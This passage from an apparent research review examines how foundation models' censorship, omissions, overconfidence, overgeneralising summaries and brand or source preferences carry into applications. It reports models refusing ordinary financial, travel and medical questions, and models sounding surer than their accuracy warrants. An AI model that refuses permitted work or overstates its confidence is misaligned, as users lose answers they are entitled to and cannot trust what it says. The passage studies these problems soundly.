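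Liu and colleagues argue that restrictions in a model's weights carry over to every copy and fine-tuned version, while filters in the provider's service do not. This must be true of exact copies, but it is not true of every fine-tuned version, since Perplexity retrained R1 to answer the questions it used to avoid.

A model that refuses fewer questions may still leave out as much. On Frank's 16 Chinese questions, Qwen3-8B (2025) refused 25%, and two Qwen3.5 models (2026) refused none. An AI judge rated how closely the remaining answers followed the Party's narrative, from 1 to 5. Qwen3-8B averaged 4.83 and both newer models scored 5.00, so the newer models apparently gave slanted answers where the older one had refused. The sample is tiny, and the judge found slant too readily. In a related check, a human reviewer agreed with 14 of its 43 "evasive" labels.

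Later figures for Qwen come from Interpretic AI, a company with an interest in the result. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), the company measured censorship in Qwen3.8-27B and then released its own version with the censorship removed. By November 1, no outside team had replicated the measurements.

A model's country of origin is not enough to predict its behaviour. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that some Chinese models criticise the government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed who had documented it. A model's behaviour can also vary with language. In a test by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

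### Refusals inside applications

The clearest evidence from an application comes from a RAG system that answers questions about companies' annual reports. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), eight models from Chinese providers refused to answer in only 18 of 23,736 attempts, or 0.08%. But three DeepSeek models all refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. GLM 5 refused questions about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions protests in Hong Kong. The questions were purely financial, and the retrieved passages appear to have triggered the refusals.

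The study attributes these refusals to content filters that the providers put around their models. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through the API of its developer, Moonshot, but answered all 20 through another company's service. A builder who replaced Kimi with a different vendor's model would see the refusals disappear and might conclude that the model had caused them, even though using Kimi through the other service would also have removed them.

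Sometimes the provider's filter and the model both cause omissions. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with influence campaigns. Kimi K3 complied 64 percentage points less often with claims critical of China than with benign ones. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before the model could answer, which explains at most 27.5 of the 64 points. When the weights are public, a builder can run the model without the provider's filters and compare the results with the API's. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders can't separate the filter's effect from the model's when the model is closed.

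An application can fail to answer even a nonpolitical question because the underlying model refuses it. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

The health app that stopped working on a test version of iOS 27 is an example from outside China, though the evidence for it is one developer's account. In the forum post *Foundation Models*, the developer reported that two features with differently structured prompts both failed, and that a more permissive guardrail setting made no difference. The prompts included words such as "progesterone" and "diabetes", and the developer suspected that the new model was rejecting medical language in general. Another developer replied that a journaling app had similar trouble on iOS 27 but worked on iOS 26. Two complaints are too few to show how common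 the problem was.

### Why omissions are harder to notice than errors

The health app's developer could easily notice the problem because every prompt failed. If the model had refused only one prompt in fifty, a few users would have seen an empty summary and the developer might never have heard about it. Liu and colleagues note that outsiders can find and count deleted social-media posts, but only the user who receives a refusal sees it. An application can hide the refusal even from that user. For instance, if the news digest skipped any article that returned an error, a reader would see nine stories instead of ten.

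Selection is even harder to spot. A reader can check a false statement against the article, but to notice that the library summary leaves out the petition, they must already know about it or open the article, which the summary was supposed to save them from doing. Pan and Xu expect the greatest harm to people who know little about a subject, since they ask in order to learn and have nothing to compare the answer with. A stock answer makes this worse because it looks complete.

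Automated factual checks can miss omissions too. A common method checks each claim in a summary against the source, so a summary that copied the first three sentences of the library story would pass. To detect an omission, the software also needs a list of what the answer could have included, which is why the PoliFrameQA researchers had to extract 71,400 facts before they could score any model.

A model's written reasoning sometimes includes material that its final answer leaves out. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics from articles that China had censored. It gave no answer on 12 of them (1.9%). On another 72 (11.1%), its reasoning used keywords from the topic but its final answer used none. Some of those answers may have covered the same content in different words. An application that shows only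 the final answer would hide any difference between the reasoning and the answer from its users.

Even readers who suspect an omission can't easily find its cause. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that people who use AI products can often see little of the models and data behind them. From the summary alone, a reader can't tell whether the model dropped the petition, the builder's software cut it off, or the article never mentioned it.

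## Does a model's overconfidence carry into the answers and summaries of an application?

A summary is overconfident if it presents the library's £400,000 saving as settled when the article called it an early estimate. Overconfidence like this is easier to measure than framing or omission because researchers can check whether the answers to many questions are right.

### How to measure overconfidence

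The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers record a model's confidence in each of its answers, sort the answers into bins by confidence (usually ten bins, each 10 percentage points wide), and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct:

ECE = Σ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) · |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|

*N* is the total number of answers, and |*B*ₘ| is the number in bin *m*. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 55 are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. If the model also gives 300 answers at 60% confidence and 180 are correct, the gap in the second bin is zero. The ECE is then (100/400) × 0.35, or about 0.09.

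Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model can have a high ECE because it is underconfident. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Results also depend on how confidence is measured. One measure is *token probabilities*, the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, which a builder can read only if the provider makes them available. Another is a *stated percentage*, which the model writes when a prompt asks for it. The third is the answer's *hedging words*, such as "probably" or "may", which are usually the only measure an application's users see. The three can differ widely for the same model, so a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

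### Why training makes models sound surer

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the pretrained and finished versions of six open models on multiple-choice exam questions, using token probabilities to measure confidence. It tests the finished versions both with plain text, which the pretrained versions also received, and in the chat format that applications normally use.

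| ECE | Pretrained only | Finished, plain text | Finished, chat format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by 0.13. The chat format added another 0.03 to ECE. The increase in ECE was smaller for the larger model in each family, and much smaller for Llama than for Gemma.

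Pretraining favours good calibration because it penalises a model for giving the correct next token too low a probability. Later stages of training have other aims. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier research for why preference training could make a model overconfident. One is that the reward models it uses tend to score confident answers highly whether or not they are correct, so the model learns to sound confident. The other is that it concentrates probability on the preferred answer until the alternatives have almost none, which is called preference collapse. The finished models had been through both instruction tuning and preference training, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

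The study found that models express more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. The researchers placed the same answer in either the model's or the user's part of the conversation, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. The gap averaged 18 points when the model gave a percentage and 27 points when it chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 11 and 22 points. If these models simply flattered users, they would express more confidence in answers that appeared to be the user's.

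An application that asks the model to rate the answer it has just given will therefore get an inflated rating. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the answer as the user's when asking for the rating. This reduced ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how they measured confidence. The builder can do this with a rented model, but the wording of the answer stays as confident as before.

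Later training explains only part of the overconfidence. When asked for percentages, even the pretrained models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.17 to 0.52. Those scores are high partly because each model had to rate all four options, three of which were wrong, but the finished models' scores were even higher.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside the models. In the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B, they found a pattern of internal activity that tracked how often the model would get a question right, with a correlation of 0.80. The pattern that tracked its stated confidence was almost unrelated to the first (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). The model therefore contained usable information about its own accuracy that its stated confidence barely reflected.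 Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal improved calibration four to seven times across three small open models. A builder who rents a model can't do this, because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

### Confidence with retrieved documents

Giving a model documents might reduce its overconfidence, since it no longer has to answer from memory. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and two of DeepSeek's distilled models. For each question, the model received three Wikipedia passages, then gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage.

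Averaged over four sets of questions, ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. ECE was between 0.17 and 0.27 on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions are easy to guess correctly, but between 0.57 and 0.76 on Bamboogle, where most questions require combining several facts.

The researchers then chose the passages themselves. When Llama received only a passage with the correct answer, its average ECE was 0.09. When they added two passages that contradicted the correct one, ECE rose to between 0.45 and 0.53, depending on the order. Llama gave many more wrong answers, but its confidence hardly changed. Two irrelevant passages raised ECE less, to 0.16, and made Llama slightly more confident. The contradictory passages were a severe test, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had written them to be plausible and they outnumbered the correct passage two to one.

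Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on about 2,000 examples that it had generated itself. They had the model judge which passages were useful and whether they agreed. It was then to ignore irrelevant passages, and to rely on what it learned in training if the passages contradicted each other or none of them helped. The researchers used software to select the responses in which the model judged the passages correctly and its confidence best matched whether the answer was right. This selection required questions with known answers and passages that the researchers had already labelled by type.

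Fine-tuning lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.11 on average. Llama's ECE fell from 0.41 to 0.27, but its accuracy also fell by about 5 percentage points, while the other three models became slightly more accurate. Putting the rules in the prompt without fine-tuning lowered Llama's ECE to 0.31, about two thirds of the improvement from fine-tuning. Even after fine-tuning, every model's average ECE stayed above 0.25, a level the researchers consider unsatisfactory. As a side effect, the rule for contradictory passages gives the backbone's learned associations more influence whenever the documents disagree.

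NOVA also compares models using the same keyword search. Average ECE was 0.41 for Llama and 0.55 for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, so replacing the Qwen model with Llama would remove about a quarter of the calibration error. Part of that difference may come from accuracy, because if two models always state 90% confidence, the one that is wrong more often will have the higher ECE. The other three quarters could come from a habit both models share or from the retrieved documents. Testing the same model with and without documents would show which.

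### The same model with and without search

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four commercial models with and without their providers' own web search tools. The latest version of the paper reports tests from August 2026. The 783 questions were about facts that predated the models' training cut-offs, so the models could in principle answer without searching. Each model gave a confidence score with its answer and, when search was available, chose whether to use it.

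| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | ECE without search | ECE with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 75% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 87% | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Search made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. Kale concludes that having search available inflates confidence, but overconfidence can't account for all of the calibration error. Even if a model gave every wrong answer with 100% confidence, overconfidence could add no more to its expected calibration error (ECE) than the share of its answers that were wrong. GPT-5-mini was wrong about 15% of the time with search, so at least 0.12 of its ECE of 0.27 must come from correct answers that it was too unsure about. The same calculation shows some underconfidence in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet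 4.6.

These results suggest that an application doesn't simply inherit its model's calibration. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 were equally well calibrated without search, yet their calibration errors with search were 0.27 and 0.17. The choice of backbone clearly mattered, but testing the models alone would not have shown which would be better calibrated in a search application.

Overconfidence carried over more directly in a much smaller model. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 3B without tools, with a search tool, and with a search tool after reinforcement learning had trained it to search better. They compared the model's confidence on the questions that all three versions got wrong. On one set of general-knowledge questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 88% without tools, 90% with search and 95% after the extra training, so nearly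 all of the overconfidence was there before the model could search.

Letting the model run computer code had the opposite effect. On competition maths problems, its confidence in wrong answers fell from 97% to 92%, and to 87% after training. Xuan and colleagues suggest that running code gives the model definite feedback, whereas search results are noisy and can make it more certain without good reason. The builder's choice of tool can therefore raise or lower the overconfidence that comes with the foundation model.

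*Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024) used token probabilities to measure models' confidence on 2,206 multiple-choice medical questions. It calculated a variant of expected calibration error (ECE) that adapts the bins so that none contains too few answers, converted here to a 0-to-1 scale. Without documents, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 had an error of 0.06 and Qwen2.5 14B had 0.12. With three unrelated documents before each question, Phi's error rose to 0.34, while Qwen's stayed at 0.12.

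The documents left Phi's accuracy at 52% but raised the average probability it gave to its wrong answers from 0.51 to 0.80. A builder who chose Phi because it was better calibrated without documents would have had a much more overconfident application whenever the search failed. The application inherits this distortion from the model, since switching to Qwen would remove most of it, but the distortion appears only when the model has documents to read.

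### Summaries that claim more than the source

A summariser rarely states its confidence as a percentage, so readers have to judge it from the wording. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

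The study counted a conclusion as generalised if it had any of three features that make it broader. A summary might turn a finding about some of the people studied into a claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective". It might change the past tense to the present, so a treatment that "reduced" symptoms in a trial now "reduces" them. Or it might turn a finding into a recommendation. The study did not check whether the broader claims were true, so it measures how faithful the summaries were to their sources and not calibration in the strict sense.

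Across all the models, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts. In the models' summaries of full articles, the odds were 6.7 times as high as in the articles and 4.85 times as high as in summaries experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

Peters and Chin-Yee describe the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain a generalised conclusion, which is easy to misunderstand because the figure is a ratio of odds. If 40% of the experts' summaries contained one, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did, a little under twice the experts' share. The comparison covered only OpenAI's models and DeepSeek.

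When the models summarised abstracts, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 39 times those of the originals for Llama 3.3 70B, 9 times for ChatGPT-4o and about 3 times for DeepSeek. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the originals. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo, for which the odds were about 2.6 times those of the originals.

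Because the models summarised the same texts, these gaps are good evidence that the choice of foundation model affects how much a summary overstates its source. The comparison does not fully isolate the model's effect, though, because the researchers used some models through an API and others through public chat websites, which may add their own instructions.

A prompt that told the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. For ChatGPT-4o, the share of medical summaries with such a conclusion rose from 65% to 80%. The share among the original abstracts was 20%. Asking the models to work step by step made no significant difference overall.

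A lower *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, seemed to help. The odds were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. Builders can usually change this setting through an API, but users of chat websites usually can't.

Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newest models in March 2025, so these rates may not apply to current ones. A later study, *Generics in science communication* (2026), suggests that the underlying preference for broad claims lasted at least until ChatGPT-5. In that study, people and models judged scientific statements rather than writing summaries. The models rated broad, unqualified claims more highly than either scientists or laypeople did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred such claims for reporting science, while people clearly disliked them. If a model rates "the drug reduces pain" as being as credible as a more limited version, that could explain why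 its summaries drop the limits. But the study didn't test whether the models that rated these claims highest also wrote the most overgeneralised summaries.

### Rewriting the finished answer

A builder who can't retrain the foundation model can still edit its answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, RALC, that changes the hedging in a finished answer.

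RALC first estimates how confident the answer is. One way is to have three other models read it and score how sure it sounds. Another is to generate 20 answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. If that group has 18 of the 20 answers, the confidence is 0.9.

The next step corrects this estimate using the model's past record:

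μ′ = σ(*w* · logit(μ) + *b*)

Here μ is the original confidence and μ′ the corrected one. The logit function converts a probability into log-odds, and σ converts it back. The method learns *w* and *b* from earlier answers marked as right or wrong. With *w* = 1 and *b* = −1.5, for example, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.67. RALC then looks up hedging phrases that readers would take to mean about 67%, and another model rewrites the answer using them.

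The builder needs questions with known correct answers to learn *w* and *b*. Yeh and colleagues used the first 30% of each of three question sets for this, had a model mark the answers, and tested RALC on the rest. The list of hedging phrases doesn't require known answers, because models proposed the phrases and scored how confident each one sounds.

Using agreement among the 20 answers, RALC lowered the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59%, averaged over five open models. It did substantially better than a prompt that told the model to hedge. When the researchers learned the correction on one question set and applied it to another, the error still fell in every case, by 12% to 62% depending on the sets and how confidence was estimated. The result depends on models' judgements of how confident the rewritten answers sounded, although the researchers had compared those models' judgements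 with people's.

When *w* is positive, the correction formula can raise or lower confidence scores but can't change their order. If a model sounds equally sure of its right and wrong answers, the formula can only make them all sound less sure. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found this problem with a similar correction, which reduced ECE to between 0.17 and 0.19 but left more than half of the wrong answers overconfident. Training the model to state its confidence reduced ECE to 0.04 and left only about 3% of wrong answers overconfident. Agreement among 20 answers gives RALC new information about which answers are doubtful, but generating that many for every question takes a lot of computation.

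RALC has to be refitted when the model changes, as does an embedder tuned to offset one model's slant. RALC is also less suitable for summaries than for answers, because it would adjust the sentence about the library's £400,000 saving according to how likely the claim was to be true, whereas a faithful summary would report that council staff had called the saving an early estimate.

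## Do recommenders and shopping agents inherit the model's favourites?

Recommenders and shopping agents use a backbone model to choose items, such as a drill, a hotel or ten articles out of several hundred. A distortion in these choices affects sellers and publishers as well as users, because a shop the model does not choose loses the sale. A model has a *source preference* if it tends to choose items from certain outlets, shops or journals when the items are otherwise equal. It can also prefer certain brands in the same way.

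### Three designs

In the simplest shopping assistant, the foundation model recommends products from memory. When someone asks for a cordless drill, only the request limits the model's choice, so it determines which brands appear and in what order.

Other assistants search the web or a shop's catalogue and recommend something from the results. The search engine supplies the candidates, but the backbone model still affects the recommendation because it writes the search query, which may already contain a brand name, and picks from the results.

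A builder can also fine-tune the model on records of what its customers clicked, bought or watched, to predict what each customer will choose next. A preference in such a system may come from the foundation model, the records or the training method.

### The same story under different names

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested the source preferences of 12 mostly small models from six providers. They gave a model two news stories with the same content, attributed to different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. They controlled for the order of the stories and repeated the test for every pair of outlets. A model with no source preference would choose each outlet about half the time. Similar tests used research papers from different journals and products from different online shops.

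Larger models had stronger preferences than smaller ones, and the models with strong preferences largely ranked the same sources highest. Khan and colleagues suggest that overlapping web training data could explain this. If so, a swap test could miss many of an application's inherited favourites.

The preferences also depended on the subject. When the models recommended reading for a seminar, they chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health and medicine, but 19% of the time for computer vision. They chose the retailer BestBuy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. A source preference is not always a flaw, since a person with no time to read the papers might also rely on a journal's name.

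Other preferences were harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was identified by name, but only 53% when it was identified by its X handle, @apfactcheck. A builder can't reliably discover such preferences by asking the model. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-Mini directly, it seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers on X, but when it actually chose between sources, it gave more weight to those with more followers.

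The researchers also tested real articles from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centre and right-leaning coverage of the same event. For each of 3,855 events, the model chose one of three articles. They ran the test with the outlets' names hidden, shown and swapped between articles. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centre outlets, and were even less likely to choose right-leaning articles when the names were shown. But the models did choose right-leaning articles when these carried the name of a left-leaning or centre outlet. Counting only how often a model recommends left-leaning outlets could therefore make a preference for certain names look like a preference for left-leaning content.

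Two of the 12 models started from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B. Meta instruction-tuned one, and DeepSeek made the other by distilling R1 into it. Their source preferences differed markedly, so pretraining alone can't have determined them. The distilled model may have picked up R1's favourites, but R1 was not among the 12 models tested. A builder who replaces a Llama model with a distilled version of the same size can't assume the application will keep recommending the same sources.

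### Source preferences in real searches

In those tests, the researchers decided which items the model saw. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let 12 models run their own web searches, using 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and scholarly papers. Each search returned up to ten results, and the model could select several.

A model might select Amazon's products more often because they fit the request better. To rule this out, the researchers had another model check, without seeing the source, which of the user's requirements each result met. They compared two results only if they came from different sources and met exactly the same requirements. They also showed each list in every rotation, so that each result appeared once in every position, and compared the two results' outcomes at the same position.

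In each comparison, the model selects only the first result, only the second, or both or neither, which counts as a tie. From these outcomes the researchers estimated a rating β for every source, much as a chess federation rates players from wins, losses and draws. The method allows for the fact that some sources faced stronger competition than others. The average source has a rating of zero, and a source's *preference score* is

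τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν·e^(β/2)),

where ν reflects how common ties are. The score is the predicted difference between the selection rates of that source and an average one. With β = 1 and ν = 4, for example, τ is about 0.17, so the model would select the source's items 17 percentage points more often.

All 12 models preferred some sources and avoided others in every domain. Among the four most common sources in each domain, the median score was +15 points for a preferred source and −18 for an avoided one. These are the scores of six of the models for three large shopping sites:

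| Model | Amazon | Walmart | eBay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −6 | +11 | −18 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | +16 | +24 | +23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +6 | +11 | +12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +14 | +15 | +9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +27 | +25 | −1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +26 | +20 | +1 |

Switching an application from GPT-5.4-nano to GPT-5.6-Luna, both from OpenAI, would change it from avoiding eBay to favouring eBay. All 12 models preferred Walmart, so switching among them could reduce that preference but not remove it. Replacing Llama 4 Maverick with Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, would cut it from 25 points to 11.

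Song and colleagues then compared pairs of results in which the better one met every requirement the worse one met, plus one more. They counted only cases where the model selected exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred source and the better one from an avoided source, the model chose the worse result 68% of the time (the median across models and domains). When the sources were swapped, it did so 2% of the time. With two neutral sources, the figure was 19%.

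The 68% excludes comparisons in which the model selected both items or neither, so it does not mean that users receive a worse item in two thirds of searches. The "worse" item may also have had advantages that no requirement covered, such as a clearer description.

### How much the name matters

To separate the effect of the name from such differences between items, the researchers compared scores with the web addresses and source names in the search results hidden and then restored. Restoring them raised the average score of preferred sources by 5.8 points and lowered the average for avoided sources by 5.9. For most models, the web address alone accounted for over 80% of the change. Both shifts are much smaller than the median scores of +15 and −18, which suggests that much of the preference came from the items themselves, though the comparison is rough because the medians cover a narrower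 set of sources.

The researchers also showed models two items at a time and swapped their source labels. This is the cleanest test of the source name's effect, because the titles and descriptions stayed the same. In every domain, every model chose an item more often when it carried a preferred source's label, although a few of the differences were not statistically significant. In shopping, the gap ranged from 19 points for GPT-5.4-nano to 65 for Llama 4 Maverick. These gaps are hard to compare with the earlier shifts of about 6 points, which came from choices among ten results. In that setting, a model often selects neither item in a pair, which counts as a tie.

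### Why some instructions work

Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source when choosing among the AllSides articles. The instruction had little effect and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centre outlets. Song and colleagues report that one instruction did reduce source preference, but a second one they tried did not.

They had noticed that when a product page gave no price, models sometimes justified choosing a preferred shop on the grounds that it was usually cheap. They tested three ways to counter this assumption. One was to add the same price to both products. Another was to tell the model that the source had no relation to the price. The last was to tell it that the avoided retailer was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the item from the preferred source, calculated from the published changes:

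| Model | No change | Same price added | Told source is unrelated to price | Told avoided retailer is cheap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Telling a model to disregard the source failed in both studies. The instruction that worked stated a different belief about the retailer. Similarly, in the stereotype experiments on WinoBias, a general instruction to avoid bias had little effect, while stating the opposite stereotype had much more.

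In another test, Khan and colleagues asked models to choose among sellers on Amazon. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer in 48.4% of cases, rising to 70% when it was told to prioritise price. This instruction also gave the model something specific to act on. But most Amazon sellers are little known, so the model had few existing preferences to overcome. The test doesn't show that the same instruction would stop a model from favouring Walmart.

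Missing prices explain only part of the preference. Adding them removed most of Tulu's preference but hardly affected Qwen's. The instruction that worked requires the builder to know which retailer the model avoids and to make a claim about that retailer's prices that may be false.

### Do well-known brands always win?

Three studies from 2026 reached apparently conflicting conclusions about brands. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices and descriptions. One product in each list had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

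The real brands' advantage mostly disappeared once the products differed. Choosing between two products, the models picked a real brand with clearly worse specifications less than 5% of the time. Chu and Hou estimate by interpolation that an invented brand needs a rating only 0.075 stars higher on average to be chosen half the time, but the models differed widely. When the invented brand had the smallest rating advantage tested, GPT chose it 92% of the time, Gemini 83% and Claude only 22%. An assistant built on Claude would therefore have favoured the known brand much more than one built on GPT.

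Surprisingly, an advantage of only 0.075 stars outweighed a famous brand for Chu and Hou's models, while models in live searches often chose an item that failed a requirement. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a large gap in quality hides a model's bias, because the better option is obvious, and that a small gap reveals it, but 0.075 stars is a small gap too. A likelier explanation is that Chu and Hou's models could compare two numbers while everything else was equal. A model reading ordinary search results has to work out from incomplete descriptions which item is better, which leaves more room for a familiar name to influence the choice.

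The models also responded to claims that only looked like evidence. When Chu and Hou added invented clinical results to an unknown brand's description and left its specifications unchanged, that brand beat the known one 73% of the time on average. When all nine unknown brands' descriptions included such claims, the known brand recovered and won 94% of the time.

In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar questions from the Italian market about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance, and travel. They collected 19,200 answers, half of them with web search available, and measured each brand's popularity by the number of Google searches for its name. With web search available, the models mentioned and cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

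This shows that popular brands appear more often, but not that the models exaggerate their popularity. People also search for those brands more than for the average brand, perhaps by a much larger factor, and some of them may offer better products.

Web search did not weaken the link with popularity. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it. One possible reason is that the underlying model includes brands it already favours in its search queries. In travel, when GPT mentioned a brand from the most popular fifth, its first query had already named that brand 45% of the time, compared with 7% for the least popular fifth. In insurance, the figures were only 8% and 1%. The search results also mattered, since answers based on similar queries tended to mention similar brands.

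In a separate experiment, Monaco and colleagues had four models rank five product pages and changed only the names on one of them. That page's average rank worsened from 3.21 with its real brand and product names to 3.65 with invented ones. This effect is much smaller than the one Chu and Hou found, probably because the five pages differed in content and gave the models other reasons to choose. The page also ranked higher under another real brand's name than under an invented one, but that brand's popularity made no significant difference. Popularity may therefore matter mainly when a model decides which brands to consider, while recognition helps a brand once it is on the list.

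Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested that first step in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*. With web search turned off, they asked six models for recommendations in five categories, including cordless drills and hiking jackets, 40 times per model in each category. They drew up the list of competing brands mostly from market data, so they could also see which established brands the models never named. DeWalt appeared in every list of drills, but the models never named Craftsman drills or L.L.Bean jackets.

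Malthouse and colleagues found little evidence of popularity bias, but they measured popularity by *salience*, a market-research score for leading brands. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that researchers have not agreed on how to measure popularity bias. When Malthouse and colleagues compared brands by Google searches instead, searches were the strongest of five predictors of how prominently the models recommended a brand. Monaco and colleagues also measured popularity by Google searches, so the two studies largely agree.

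Some of the missing brands appeared when requests were more detailed. When the prompt described a particular buyer's needs and budget, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of the lists and L.L.Bean in 5.4%. When it used language from the companies' marketing, the figures rose to 81.3% and 88.5%. The models had information about both brands but didn't use it when the request was just for a drill or a jacket. A builder could reduce these omissions by asking users what they need before the model recommends anything.

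The wording of a request can also change the result in ways the user didn't intend. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of Indian and American restaurants and asked for 20 recommendations. Llama 3.1 70B recommended an average of 5.9 more Indian restaurants when the request mixed Hindi and English than when it used Southern American English. GPT-OSS 120B showed no significant difference. The translations sometimes added details, such as a wish for "tasty" food, so language may not explain the whole effect.

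### Does fine-tuning on user behaviour remove the favourites?

With enough records of user behaviour, fine-tuning should in principle replace the backbone's favourites with the customers'. As *SPRec* (2024) explains, this kind of training minimises

KL(*p*(*y*|*x*) ‖ π(*y*|*x*)),

which measures how far the model's probabilities π for the next item *y*, given a user's history *x*, are from the frequencies *p* in the records. If 30% of customers who bought a tent went on to buy a stove, the ideal model would give the stove a probability of 30%, whatever the backbone preferred before. But few customers have exactly the same history, so the model has to generalise, often from the items' titles. Its earlier associations can still influence how it does this.

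Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Item-side Fairness of Large Language Model-based Recommendation System*, looked for signs of both influences. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on users' choices of films from MovieLens and games from Steam, and compared it with SASRec, a conventional recommender. They divided the items into groups and calculated

GU(*G*) = (group *G*'s share of recommendations) − (its share of users' past choices).

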